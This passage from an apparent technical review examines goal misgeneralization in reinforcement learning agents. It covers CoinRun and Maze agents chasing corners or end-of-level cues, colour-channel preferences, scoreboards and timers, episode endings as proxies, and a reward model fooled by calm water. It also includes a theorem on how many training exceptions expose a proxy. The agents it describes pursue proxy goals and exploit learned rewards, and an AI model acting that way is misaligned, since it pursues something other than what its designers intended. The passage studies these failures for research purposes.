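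The mouse's choice was partly predictable. Always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time, but a statistical model that used three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. Even after the researchers controlled for path length, the mouse was more likely to go to cheese that was closer in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

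They then looked for the parts of the network responsible. About halfway through, the network produces 128 small grids of numbers, called channels, and eleven of these had high values where the cheese was. To check whether the network used this information, they replaced the values in the eleven channels with values from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

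Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer was often enough to send the mouse to a location the researchers had chosen, although it didn't work for every location. The network seems able to take a location and find a way there, since a habit of going up and right would not produce this result.

But that location is the cheese's, and the cheese is the true goal. The channels may also only record where the cheese is, as information that the rest of the network uses some of the time. The evidence for the corner is weaker. Mini and colleagues found a pattern of numbers that made the mouse more likely to go to the top right when they added it to the network's activity. Subtracting the pattern did not make the mouse less likely to go there, which would be surprising if the pattern were the network's representation of the corner as a goal.

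*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the same network, examined the network's last image-processing layer. Many channels in that layer can be read as instructions to go up, right, down or left. These instructions led to the cheese when it was in the usual area, but often pointed along the path to the top right when it was elsewhere. This helps to locate the failure, but the instructions could come from a stored destination or from a learned preference for paths that lead up and right.

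Newer experiments suggest that agents of this kind can have fairly consistent preferences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 108 agents learned to find particular objects in mazes, such as a red cross. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. They gave every object a score for each agent, such that

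P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Nothing in training required the agents' choices to fit on one scale. But these goals were objects in varying places, so the result gives little evidence about whether a corner or a direction can be a goal in the same sense. An agent that was just drawn more strongly to some shapes and colours than others would also get consistent scores.

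A designer can repair a generator without knowing whether the agent learned a direction or a place, because rewards in the original training levels would correct neither a habit of running right nor a desire to reach the end. The distinction matters more for predicting what an agent will do somewhere new. In CoinRun, the passable wall separated the two possibilities, and the agent kept running right. The equivalent test for Maze would be to surround a maze of the usual kind with a larger one, so that the old corner is no longer at the edge. A mouse that was heading for the old corner should stop there, while one that prefers to go up and right should carry on. Even this result would be hard to interpret, since a mouse that carried on might be looking for the new corner.

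## Colours, backgrounds and visual themes as cues

A level generator chooses a level's images as well as its layout, and the images can also become cues. The goal object may always have the same colour and shape, so that either one identifies it. The generator may use one background when the coin is on the left and another when it is on the right. The background may also scroll as the agent advances, showing how far the agent has moved through the level.

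### The yellow line and the yellow gem

Langosco and colleagues tested colour against shape in a second version of Maze. They replaced the cheese with a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, so its position no longer predicted anything. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both at random places. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where it had to pass through the red line to get there.

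Every training maze contained only one object, a yellow line. Reaching the yellow object and reaching the line earned the same reward, so the distinguishing share α was zero. The same ambiguity arises if the cheese always lies on a dish. But a dish or a corner is clearly not the cheese, whereas colour and shape are both features of the line. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designer meant the agent to collect lines.

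Earlier researchers concluded that an agent had generalized by colour rather than shape. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents and ran more than 10 million test episodes.

The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 for the agent, which leaves each square of the largest mazes two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. In the original test, the agent may often have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line, so the 89% is weak evidence of a preference.

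Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler version with 5 by 5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colours. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so poor visibility was not the whole explanation.

### A colour channel rather than a colour

The 100 agents trained next differed only in the random seed, which set both the network's starting weights and the training levels. An agent's preference for an object was the share of test mazes in which it reached that object first. An agent on its way to one object steps on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so a share of 80% counted as a full preference.

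Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference and still navigated well. When the experimenters swapped the red line for a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem. A preference for yellow can't explain this difference, since neither line is yellow.

The proposed explanation lies in how computers store colour. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, with no blue. On a black background, this is what each grid contains:

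| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |

Suppose an agent has learned to find its goal in the green channel. Between the yellow gem and the red line, it goes to the gem, because only the gem shows up in that channel, and it seems to care about colour. Between the gem and the green line, both are equally bright in that channel and differ only in shape, so the agent may go to the line and seem to care about shape. An agent that uses the red channel would show the opposite pattern.

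A yellow line appears in both the red and green channels, so agents can learn to detect it through either one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the choice of channel arbitrary, but they think the background influences it. Maze's background textures contain more of some colours than others, so an object may stand out better in one channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for the red and green lines became much more alike. Given a choice between a red line and a green one, about as many of these agents preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference. A background can therefore affect what an agent learns about its goal even if the background doesn't predict the reward.

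The channel explanation is incomplete. If it were complete, an agent's choice between the green and red lines would closely predict its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, but the first choice accounted for only 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had also learned something about shape.

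Another result contradicts the explanation more directly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the goal appears in only one channel. They expected these agents to choose a yellow line over a red gem, since the yellow line looks exactly like the training goal in the red channel. Instead, the agents split roughly evenly between the two, a result the researchers say they can't explain.

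### Do networks prefer colour to shape?

These results undermine the claim that networks prefer colour. Most agents chose the yellow gem over the red line, but that preference depended partly on the colour of the competing line, the background and the random seed. The effect of the seed makes it risky to draw conclusions from a few training runs. In a separate set of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and still strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

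A more recent experiment found the opposite preference. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* trained one agent on each of the twelve combinations of three colours and four shapes. When these agents met unfamiliar objects, the shape of the training goal usually influenced their choices more than its colour did. Of all the features, a cross had the strongest influence and black had the weakest. The researchers attribute the preference for shape to convolutional networks, which scan an image for small local patterns and which earlier work had found to favour shape. But Ramanauskas and Şimşek also used a convolutional network, so the type of network alone can't explain the different results. The newer study trained each agent with only one seed, although averaging over many combinations partly makes up for this.

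The same paper has a simple model of how an object's features share the credit for a reward. Each feature has a learning rate k, which determines how fast it gains value during training. In the simplest version, an agent trained to reach a red cross values a blue cross at this fraction of what it values the red cross:

k(cross) / (k(cross) + k(red)).

If the rate for "cross" is four times the rate for "red", a blue cross gets 80% of the value and a red ring gets 20%. Both features gain value because both predict the reward perfectly. The full model fits the agents' choices better because it also lets training on one feature change the value of others.

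The order of training matters too. When the researchers trained an agent on one goal and then on another, the features of the first goal kept some of their value, even if the second goal didn't have them. If both goals were red, the agent valued the second goal's shape much less than it would have without the shared colour. So if a level generator makes every goal red and the designer corrects it halfway through training, the agent may still seek red things.

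### Themes that go with a position or a difficulty

A generator can also link its artwork to the layout. If desert levels always have the coin on the left and forest levels always have it on the right, an agent could learn to go left in the desert and right in the forest without ever looking for the coin.

A programmer could accidentally link backgrounds to difficulty. For example, a generator might use the remainder from dividing the seed by 3 to set the difficulty, and the remainder from dividing the same seed by 6 to choose one of six backgrounds. The second remainder determines the first, so each background appears at only one difficulty. Counting difficulties and backgrounds separately would not reveal the link, because each difficulty comes up equally often, and so does each background.

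A background linked to difficulty is usually less harmful than one linked to position, because the agent can't use it to work out where to go. It mainly helps the critic predict the return, since hard levels take longer and kill the character more often. The actor might also learn to jump early in ice levels if these always have wide chasms. It would then play badly in an easy ice level, while still pursuing the right goal.

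The artwork can also reveal which goal applies. In Plunder, a Procgen game about pirate ships, a sign in the bottom left corner shows the colour of the ships to sink. If the generator always paired each enemy colour with the same background, the agent could ignore the sign and use the background instead. It would then sink the wrong ships if the pairing changed.

Procgen itself doesn't seem to have such links. According to the documentation for US Army Research Lab's *Procgen OOD Benchmark*, an extension of the suite, the original levels choose backgrounds, character pictures and platform difficulties independently of one another. The extension lets an experimenter withhold a fraction of any of these in training and bring them back at test. This measures how an agent copes with unfamiliar artwork, but not whether the agent has used the artwork to predict something else.

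The original suite has four switches for artwork, according to a copy of its documentation on GitHub:

| Switch | Default | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| `use_backgrounds` | On | Pure black backgrounds |
| `restrict_themes` | Off | Games with several themes use only one |
| `use_monochrome_assets` | Off | Single-coloured rectangles replace the drawn objects |
| `use_generated_assets` | Off | Randomly generated artwork replaces the drawn artwork |

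EnvPool, a library for running many games in parallel, lists the same switches and defaults. The switches let an experimenter remove or replace artwork, but none links a theme to a coin position or a difficulty. To add such a link, the experimenter would have to edit the game's code, which is often less than 300 lines long.

The switches can also change which cues are available. With monochrome rectangles, objects have nearly the same shape and differ mainly in colour, so an agent trained this way can't learn the shape of a coin. Restricting a game to one theme removes any link between theme and layout, but the agent then gets no practice in other themes.

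### Backgrounds that move with the agent

In a side-scrolling game, the scenery slides backwards as the character moves forwards, so it contains information about progress. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) mapped which parts of the picture most influenced agents rewarded for moving right in *Sonic the Hedgehog*. The maps highlighted clouds and background textures, as well as the on-screen timer and score, though such maps are only suggestive evidence of what the agents relied on.

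To study this without the complications of a real game, Song and colleagues kept one game's rules and rewards fixed and varied only what the agent saw. If s is the true state of the game, the observation in level θ is

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

The function f is the same in every level and represents things like the character, monsters and items, while g_θ varies by level and represents backgrounds and textures. The function h combines the two into one observation. Since g_θ also depends on s, the background contains information about the state, but each level encodes it differently, so an agent that has learned to interpret the background in one level will misinterpret it in the next.

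The CoinRun artifact is different because the coin's position would belong to the part that never changes in this scheme. A moving background can involve both problems, since scenery slides backwards in every level of a side-scroller, but the particular cloud above the last jump appears in only one level.

### One level, many equally good policies

The simplest form of the scheme is a linear control problem. The state s is a list of numbers, such as the positions and speeds of several weights. Each action a changes the state to As + Ba, where A and B are fixed matrices. The penalty at each step is sᵀQs + aᵀRa, so the agent has to bring the state close to zero without taking large actions. The best policy is a = Ps, where P is a certain matrix.

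The agent sees the state s only through 100 signal numbers, W_c s, and 1,000 noise numbers, W_θ s. (Those are the default sizes in the paper's text, though its table of settings lists a state of only 10 numbers.) The matrix W_c is the same in every level, while W_θ is a new random matrix in each level. The agent can recover the whole state from either set of numbers, because W_cᵀW_c and W_θᵀW_θ both equal the identity matrix.

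The agent can also use a mixture of the two. Suppose it multiplies the signal numbers by λPW_cᵀ and the noise numbers by (1 − λ)PW_θᵀ, for any number λ. Its action is then

a = λPs + (1 − λ)Ps = Ps.

Every value of λ gives exactly the best action, so a single training level can't favour the policy that uses only the signal. In a new level with noise matrix W_θ′, the action becomes

a = λPs + (1 − λ)PW_θᵀW_θ′s.

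The second term averages to zero over new levels, so an agent with λ = ½ responds at half the right strength on average, with an error that varies from level to level.

Song and colleagues also analysed a one-step version, which is mathematically simpler. Their formulas imply that if all weights start at zero and the noise matrices of the m training levels don't overlap, training ends with a weight of m/(m + 1) on the signal. This is 50% with one level and 90% with nine. The training loss is then already zero, so further training doesn't increase the weight on the signal. Random starting weights make the result worse, because training never changes the parts of the weights that no training observation involves.

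In the full problem, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of noise dimensions, so ten times as many noise dimensions would make the gap about three times as large. The one-step formula doesn't support attributing this growth to the extra random starting weights that training leaves uncorrected. For a state of 10 numbers, one training level and starting weights with a variance of 1, going from 100 to 1,000 noise dimensions raises the expected test cost by only about 3%, because each leftover weight has less effect on the action. Song and colleagues suggest that training on the full problem, whose cost function has a more complicated shape, tends to reach worse solutions when there is more noise. They measured the growth but did not prove why it happens.

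Larger networks reduced the generalization gap. In the linear problem, Song and colleagues replaced one linear layer with a stack of them, which leaves the set of possible policies unchanged but alters how training searches it. They also tested three image-processing networks by showing them only the level-specific part of the observation, so the networks could do well only by memorizing. In one test, the smallest network could memorize 30 levels but not 50, the next could memorize 2 but not 5, and the largest could not memorize even 2. The largest network also generalized best in CoinRun. These results suggest that larger networks may rely less on backgrounds that change from level to level, but they give no reason to expect a larger network to ignore a cue that works in every level.

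### Recent tests with distractors

Song and colleagues noted in 2019 that in earlier tests with changing backgrounds, the backgrounds were tied only loosely or not at all to the agent's progress. Some newer tests also use random distractors. *Gaze on the Prize* (2025) added randomly placed objects to robot tasks, similar in shape and colour to the objects that mattered. *TaskSense* (2026) sampled a background image independently at every timestep. These distractors make it harder for an agent to find the relevant part of the picture, but they don't give it a false goal to pursue, because they don't predict the reward.

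The hardest setting in *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) adds 100 irrelevant signals to the agent's observations, 14 of which imitate the way reward typically builds up during an episode. These 14 rise quickly and then level off, with a regular wobble and some random noise. The paper calls them "reward-correlated", but they depend only on the time since the episode began, so they keep rising even if the agent falls over. They also appear to be plain numbers rather than parts of an image, so they test whether the agent is misled by a signal of elapsed time more than whether it is misled by a background.

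*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) discusses models that answer questions about images, and a visual cue that marks where the answer is in the image. A model given this cue still has to read the value but no longer has to search for it, so rewarding correct answers would train reading without training search. The paper recommends tasks that a model can solve only by using the visual skill the designer wants, and that are neither so easy nor so hard that nearly all its answers get the same reward.

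## Scores, timers and episode endings visible to the agent

Many games display a score or a timer in the same corner of every frame, which shows an agent's progress more directly than moving scenery does. The end of an episode can also reveal where the reward is, although the ending itself never appears in the frame.

Scores, timers and episode endings do different kinds of harm. A score shows how much reward the agent has already earned. If every level offers the same total reward, the score also shows how much is left, which helps the critic even in new levels. But the actor may learn to jump when the score is 4,350 because one training level had a gap at that point. A timer may be unrelated to reward, but in a game that always unfolds the same way, each timer reading corresponds to one correct button. If episodes end only when the agent reaches the goal, the ending can become a proxy for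 the goal.

### The Sonic scoreboard

*Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau et al., 2018) presents a benchmark of 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games. The agent sees the whole screen, including the timer and score in the top left corner. Its reward is proportional to how far right it has moved, scaled so that crossing any level earns 9,000, plus a bonus of up to 1,000 for finishing quickly. The game's own score, which counts things like destroyed enemies, does not affect this reward. An episode ends when the agent finishes the level, loses a life or reaches 4,500 timesteps, about five minutes of play.

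Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 of these levels until the agents reached a reward of 5,000, then tested them on the other 11. Most of the objects and textures in the test levels also appear in the training levels, but the layouts are new. After their saliency maps, which show influential pixels, highlighted the timer, Song and colleagues ran two more experiments.

An agent trained on only the scoreboard also reached 5,000. Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, while leaving the rest of the picture visible, raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 for a small image network called NatureCNN, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a deeper one called IMPALA. These gains of 8% and 11% are two to three times the standard deviation between runs, which was 40.

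The scoreboard therefore did some harm, but it explains little of the agents' failure in new levels. With the scoreboard covered, the better network still scored only 1,250 in testing, a quarter of the training target. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the tests used several starting positions within each level, but the remaining gap is far larger than the 120 points gained by covering the scoreboard. Cobbe and colleagues blame the small number of training levels and cite this as a reason for building CoinRun.

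It's also unclear how much of the scoreboard-only agent's 5,000 came from reading the scoreboard. The reward is for moving right, and an agent can get some way through a Sonic level by running right and jumping regularly. Nichol and colleagues wrote a program called JERK that ignores the screen. It tries simple moves, records which sequences earned the most reward and replays the best ones more and more often. Over a million timesteps in each test level, JERK averaged 1,904, while a PPO agent that started from scratch and could see the screen averaged 1,489. An agent trained on a blank screen would have been a useful comparison for the scoreboard-only agent.

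JERK did this well even though the benchmark has a rule meant to defeat memorized sequences. Each new button press has a 25% chance of taking effect one frame (about a sixtieth of a second) late. This makes the game slightly unpredictable, but a sequence that worked once will often still work.

### Saliency maps and displayed scores

The saliency maps alone would have been weak evidence that the agents used the timer. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that other researchers had based on such maps, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

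Atrey and colleagues changed the state of Atari games to test whether saliency maps show what an agent relies on. In Amidar, they changed only the score displayed on the screen. The agent played worse, so it had been using the displayed score, yet its saliency maps looked much the same. In Breakout, the maps highlighted a tunnel through the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When the experimenters moved the tunnel to the other side, the maps did not reliably highlight it there.

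A map can therefore suggest which part of the screen to investigate, but researchers have to change or hide that part to find out whether the agent depends on it. Song and colleagues did this by covering the scoreboard.

### A frame counter in Pong

Across the 47 different layouts in Sonic, a timer reading alone is a poor guide to what to do, since at 12 seconds one level may have a gap and another a wall. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024) studied a simpler case in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used a version of the Atari game Pong with no randomness, restarted it after the first point, and added a bar above the playing field that grew with every frame. Since every game began identically, an agent could win by learning which move went with each length of the bar.

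Hüyük and colleagues also added distracting images to the screen. These showed the same information as the game in a different form, and each new game used one of two such forms. They then trained four agents with PPO, hiding different parts of the screen from each.

To test reliance on the bar, Hüyük and colleagues made the agent do nothing for a random number of steps at the start while the bar stayed at zero, so the bar no longer matched the ball's position. In a separate test, they kept the usual start but replaced the distracting images with new ones. The table shows each agent's regret, which is the best possible return minus the return the agent got, scaled to be at most 1. For the two test columns, they estimated the best return by training an agent in the changed game.

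| What the agent sees | Regret in training | Regret with shifted start | Regret with new distractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.001 | 0.655 | 0.699 |
| Everything except the bar | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.642 |
| Only the playing field | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Only the bar | 0.023 | 0.954 | 0.023 |

The agent that saw only the bar played almost perfectly in training without ever seeing the ball, so its almost complete failure once the start shifted was inevitable. The agent that saw everything also did badly, which is more informative because it could see the ball throughout. Hiding the bar in training reduced its regret with a shifted start from 0.655 to 0.001.

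Hüyük and colleagues also tested which part of the network was at fault. They kept the trained image-processing layers fixed and retrained only the later layers, which choose the action, in games with a shifted start. For the agent that saw everything, this removed 0.652 of the 0.655 regret. Its image layers had still provided enough information to play well, but the later layers had used it poorly. For the agent that saw only the bar, retraining reduced regret by only 0.217, because the information it needed was missing.

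An agent that uses the bar to choose its actions becomes incompetent when the bar is wrong, which is a failure of skill rather than goal misgeneralization. A timer becomes a less useful cue when there are more levels or more varied starting positions, unlike a coin that never moves. This probably partly explains why the counter was so harmful in Pong while the timer reduced the Sonic agents' performance by only about 10%.

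### Endings that coincide with the goal

Training counts no reward after an episode ends, so the ending affects what an agent learns. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) warns that this can leak information about the true reward. In Breakout, an agent rewarded only with +1 for each timestep it stays alive can score highly, because it must return the ball to stay alive, and returning the ball breaks bricks. If the agent instead gets a negative reward at each step, it will try to end the episode as quickly as possible.

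The researchers were studying agents that explore out of curiosity, so they removed the end-of-episode signal to ensure the agents weren't simply learning to avoid death. The critic then estimated future reward as if play continued past the end of an episode.

In a maze game, ending the episode can become a proxy goal for reaching the exit. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the exit gives 100, and only the exit ends an episode. In every training level, "end the episode" and "reach the exit" are then the same event, so the distinguishing share α is zero for this pair of goals. Suppose a new maze has an exit 20 steps from the start and a pit 3 steps from the start that also ends the episode. The total reward is 80 for walking to the exit and −3 for jumping into the pit. An agent that had learned to end episodes as fast as possible would jump into the pit, even though the reward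 function correctly penalizes this.

If reaching the exit gave no reward, the problem would be in the reward function instead. The agent's total reward would then be −3 for jumping into the pit and −20 for reaching the exit, so further training in mazes with pits would teach it to jump.

CoinRun partly avoids this problem because dying also ends the episode but gives no reward, so its agents learn that some endings are worthless. In Maze, an agent can end an episode early only by reaching the cheese. The 2022 experiments moved the cheese but didn't add another way to end the episode, so we can't tell from them whether any agent had learned to pursue the end of the episode as a proxy.

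### The water glass

Arriving at a goal often has side effects that an agent may also be able to produce elsewhere. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built a small grid world in which the agent carries a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and becomes calm when the agent stops. If the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, the water becomes calm on arrival, but it would also become calm if the agent stopped anywhere else.

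An ordinary reinforcement learner would probably discover this, because it sometimes stops in the wrong place while exploring and gets no reward. Chen and colleagues instead used preference learning. A neural network, the reward model, first learns a reward function from pairs of recorded episodes, each labeled to show which episode is better or that they are equally good. The agent then trains on rewards from this model rather than from the game.

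The recordings came from almost random, partly trained and expert versions of an agent. Chen and colleagues limited low-scoring recordings to 10% of the collection, to imitate real situations in which failures are expensive and therefore rare. As a result, the model saw many examples of calm water at the goal but few elsewhere. If it learns that calm water is good, the agent can collect reward by standing still anywhere.

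With the standard method and 300 comparisons, results varied widely between runs. The average true return over five runs was 12.9 ± 8.2 in an empty room and 8.7 ± 12.8 in a room with a strip of lava. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the variation to how often the reward model learned the wrong cue.

The new method picks the recordings predicted to be most informative and sorts them from best to worst, so that each new comparison also settles others. With the same number of comparisons, it averaged 18.1 in the empty room and 17.7 in the lava room, with a spread of about 2 in each. In another test with 25 runs per method, 2 runs failed with the new method and 6 with the standard one, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The standard method needed ten times as much data to produce equally consistent results.

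This is closer to a wrong reward function than to a generator artifact. The training and test levels are the same, and the agent does what the learned reward function rewards. But the reward model went wrong much as a CoinRun agent does, because its data contained too few exceptions to the spurious correlation.

### When the agent needs the clock

Hiding every timer can be a mistake, as Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) show in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. If an episode stops after a fixed number of steps, the best action can depend on how many steps are left, and an agent that can't tell the time may be unable to play well.

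Their simplest example has two states. In state A, the agent can stay, for no reward, or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and every step there gives a reward of −1. With 10 steps, jumping immediately earns 1 − 9 = −8, while jumping on the last step earns 1. An agent without a clock or a memory sees the same thing at every step in A, so if it always responds to A in the same way, the best it can do is never jump.

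Pardo and colleagues also describe a car stuck behind a slow queue. At each step, the driver can stay in the queue, which moves the car forward one place half the time, or overtake, which succeeds 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. If the exit is one place away and one step remains, overtaking is better. With ten steps left, staying in the queue throughout succeeds 99.9% of the time, while overtaking throughout succeeds only about 89% of the time. In their experiments, an agent that saw the remaining time learned to switch between the two actions, but agents that didn't see it settled on fixed mixtures of them.

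The same input that ruined the Pong agent is therefore necessary here. Pardo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of time limit. Some are part of the task, as when a robot has exactly 300 steps to travel as far as it can, and the agent should then see the remaining time. Others exist only to make training easier, for example by restarting the robot often so that it experiences more varied situations. For these, the training calculation should treat a timeout as an interruption rather than an ending.

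The difference appears in the target that the critic learns to predict. Let r be the latest reward, s′ the next state and v the critic's estimate of future return. For a limit that belongs to the task, the target is

y = r at every ending,

y = r + γv(s′, steps left) otherwise.

For a limit that exists only for training, it is

y = r when the game itself ends the episode,

y = r + γv(s′) otherwise, including at a timeout.

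Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays upright, and it never falls. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, staying upright forever has a value of 100. On the last step before a timeout, the critic's target is 1 if the timeout counts as an ending and 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100 if it counts as an interruption. If timeouts count as endings and the critic's input doesn't include the time, the same upright state has targets close to 100 early in the episode and close to 1 at the end, so the critic can only learn an average.

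The choice also changes what the agent does. In a small grid world, Pardo and colleagues placed a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner, subtracted 1 per move and stopped every episode after three steps. An agent that saw the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could get there in time, and otherwise stayed still. An agent that treated timeouts as interruptions always headed for the goal worth 50. The first policy is right if the task really ends after three steps, and the second is right if the task continues past the timeout. The standard agent, which neither saw the time nor treated timeouts as interruptions, always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was out of reach.

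Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, shows what happens if the designer picks the wrong version. With a 300-step limit and a visible clock, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained some distance but would have made it fall if the episode had continued. This is sensible if the goal is to get as far as possible in 300 steps, but it is a fault if the robot should keep going. When Pardo and colleagues treated timeouts as interruptions, a Hopper trained in only 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

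It has since become common practice to distinguish timeouts from other episode endings. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports significant improvements from treating timeouts as interruptions, especially for simulated robots that often reach the time limit. *Gymnasium* (2024) describes a standard interface for training environments with separate signals for termination, which depends on the state of the game, and truncation, which depends on time. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this separation standard for methods that learn from stored experience, and the training code in *rl-triton* (2026) also uses it.

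*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) runs episodes past their nominal limit so that the critic's targets include nearly all of the later reward. If no reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, about 460 extra steps keep the total discounted reward left out of a target below 1.

Hiding a clock often does little harm to an agent's performance, even when the time limit is part of the task. Pardo and colleagues note that agents without a clock do well if they rarely reach the limit, if they discount later rewards heavily, or if something else on the screen indicates the time, such as the distance travelled. Hiding Sonic's timer would probably do little harm too. Nichol and colleagues used γ = 0.99 for PPO, which gives almost no weight to a reward 500 steps away, so the limit can matter only in roughly the last half minute of a five-minute episode.

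If the agent needs a clock, the designer can make it harder for the agent to choose actions from the clock alone. Pardo and colleagues point out that an optimal policy can rely only on time if a task is deterministic and always starts the same way. They mention this as a possible advantage, because such policies can be easier to learn, but it also made the Pong agents fail. Varying the starting state prevents the agent from relying on time alone. Varying the time limit should also help, if the clock shows the time remaining rather than the time elapsed. With a fixed limit of 300 steps, a reading of 100 always means that 200 steps have passed. If the limit varies between 200 and 400, the same reading can mean that anywhere from 100 to 300 steps have passed. The agent can then no longer use the reading to find its place in a memorized sequence, but it can still tell whether it has time to wait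 in the queue.

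## How many exceptions it takes to break a false cue

Varying the time limit makes a clock less useful as a cue, and moving some of the coins makes the coin's position less useful. The distinguishing share α measures how common such exceptions are, as the fraction of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can lose reward. At α = 0, nothing in training corrects the proxy. In experiments with larger shares, the share needed to break the cue ranges from about 1% to more than 20%, and it also matters where the exceptions lie.

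### What a proxy-seeker loses in training

Training normally aims for the highest average return over the training levels, but it stops short of the best possible policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* allows for this with a slack, ε, and assumes that training may end at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Its theorem on this kind of training also assumes that every return lies between 0 and 1. If

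α ≤ ε,

then at least one policy within the slack pursues the proxy perfectly in the levels it meets after training and falls short of the best true return there by more than βC. As before, β is the share of distinguishing levels after training, and C is the loss that a level must make possible to count as distinguishing.

The proof builds such a policy level by level. In a non-distinguishing level, take any policy that is best for the proxy. By definition it is also best for the true goal, so it loses nothing. In a distinguishing level, take a policy that is best for the proxy and loses more than C. It can't lose more than 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1. The agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy can make all these choices, and its average loss in training is at most

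(1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α.

Suppose that 2% of the training mazes have their cheese away from the corner and the slack is 0.05. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.02 on average, which is within the slack, so training can end with this mouse. During training, a loss of 0.02 would be hard to tell from the loss caused by an occasional wrong turn. If every maze after training is distinguishing and the mouse loses more than 0.5 on each, its average loss rises to more than 0.5.

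The proof assumes that every exception may cost the proxy-seeker the full reward of 1. If it loses only L on average in the distinguishing levels, its training loss is αL, and the slack hides the proxy whenever

αL ≤ ε.

In the 5 by 5 grid described earlier, with the cheese two cells from the corner, a mouse that stays in the corner loses 0.59. A slack of 0.05 hides this loss as long as such levels make up no more than about 8% of the total. A mouse that visits the corner and then turns back for the cheese loses only 0.20, so the same slack hides its loss up to about 25%.

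### Possible is not the same as likely

The theorem proves that a proxy-seeking policy lies within the slack, but a perfect cheese-seeker does too. The theorem doesn't show how likely training is to find either one. That depends on the biases of the network and the learning algorithm, which the paper deliberately leaves out. A small α is therefore a reason to test an agent, but it isn't evidence that the agent has learned the wrong goal.

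A share of exceptions above the slack doesn't guarantee safety either. Suppose the share is 10%, the slack is 0.05 and each mistake loses the full reward. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses 0.10 on average, which is more than the slack allows. But a mouse that ignores the cheese in only half of the exceptions, perhaps those where the cheese is far from the corner, loses 0.05 and still qualifies.

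The slack is also hard to quantify. A designer would have to know the best possible return in the training levels, and the slack has to cover all of the agent's faults together. If an agent already loses 0.04 by getting lost, a slack of 0.05 leaves room for only 0.01 of loss from the proxy.

### Moving 2% of the coins

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying how often the generator put the coin at a random place. Agents trained with a randomly placed coin in just 2% of levels missed the coin much less often in the test levels, and raising that percentage reduced misses further. In their usual training set of 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels.

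They counted how often agents missed the coin in levels where it was placed at random and, separately, how often agents failed in training levels through lack of skill. An agent that dies on the way never reaches the end without the coin, so without the second count, a clumsy agent could seem to have a better goal than a skilful one.

Even the agent trained with no randomly placed coins did better than the invisible-coin baseline described earlier. The benefit of moving 2% of the coins is therefore the improvement over that agent, not the larger improvement over the baseline.

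*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* overstates this result by citing it as showing that a share of 2% prevents goal misgeneralization, since agents trained with more random coins did better still. The result also doesn't show that 2% is a threshold, because Langosco and colleagues tried no smaller positive share. The share of levels that actually distinguished the coin from the end of the level was probably a little below 2%, since some random coins land at the end or where the agent can't avoid touching them.

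### Exceptions close to the usual place

A generator can also move the goal in most levels but never very far. In Maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese randomly within a region in the upper right corner, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. The larger the region, the better the agents did in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which somewhat surprised the researchers.

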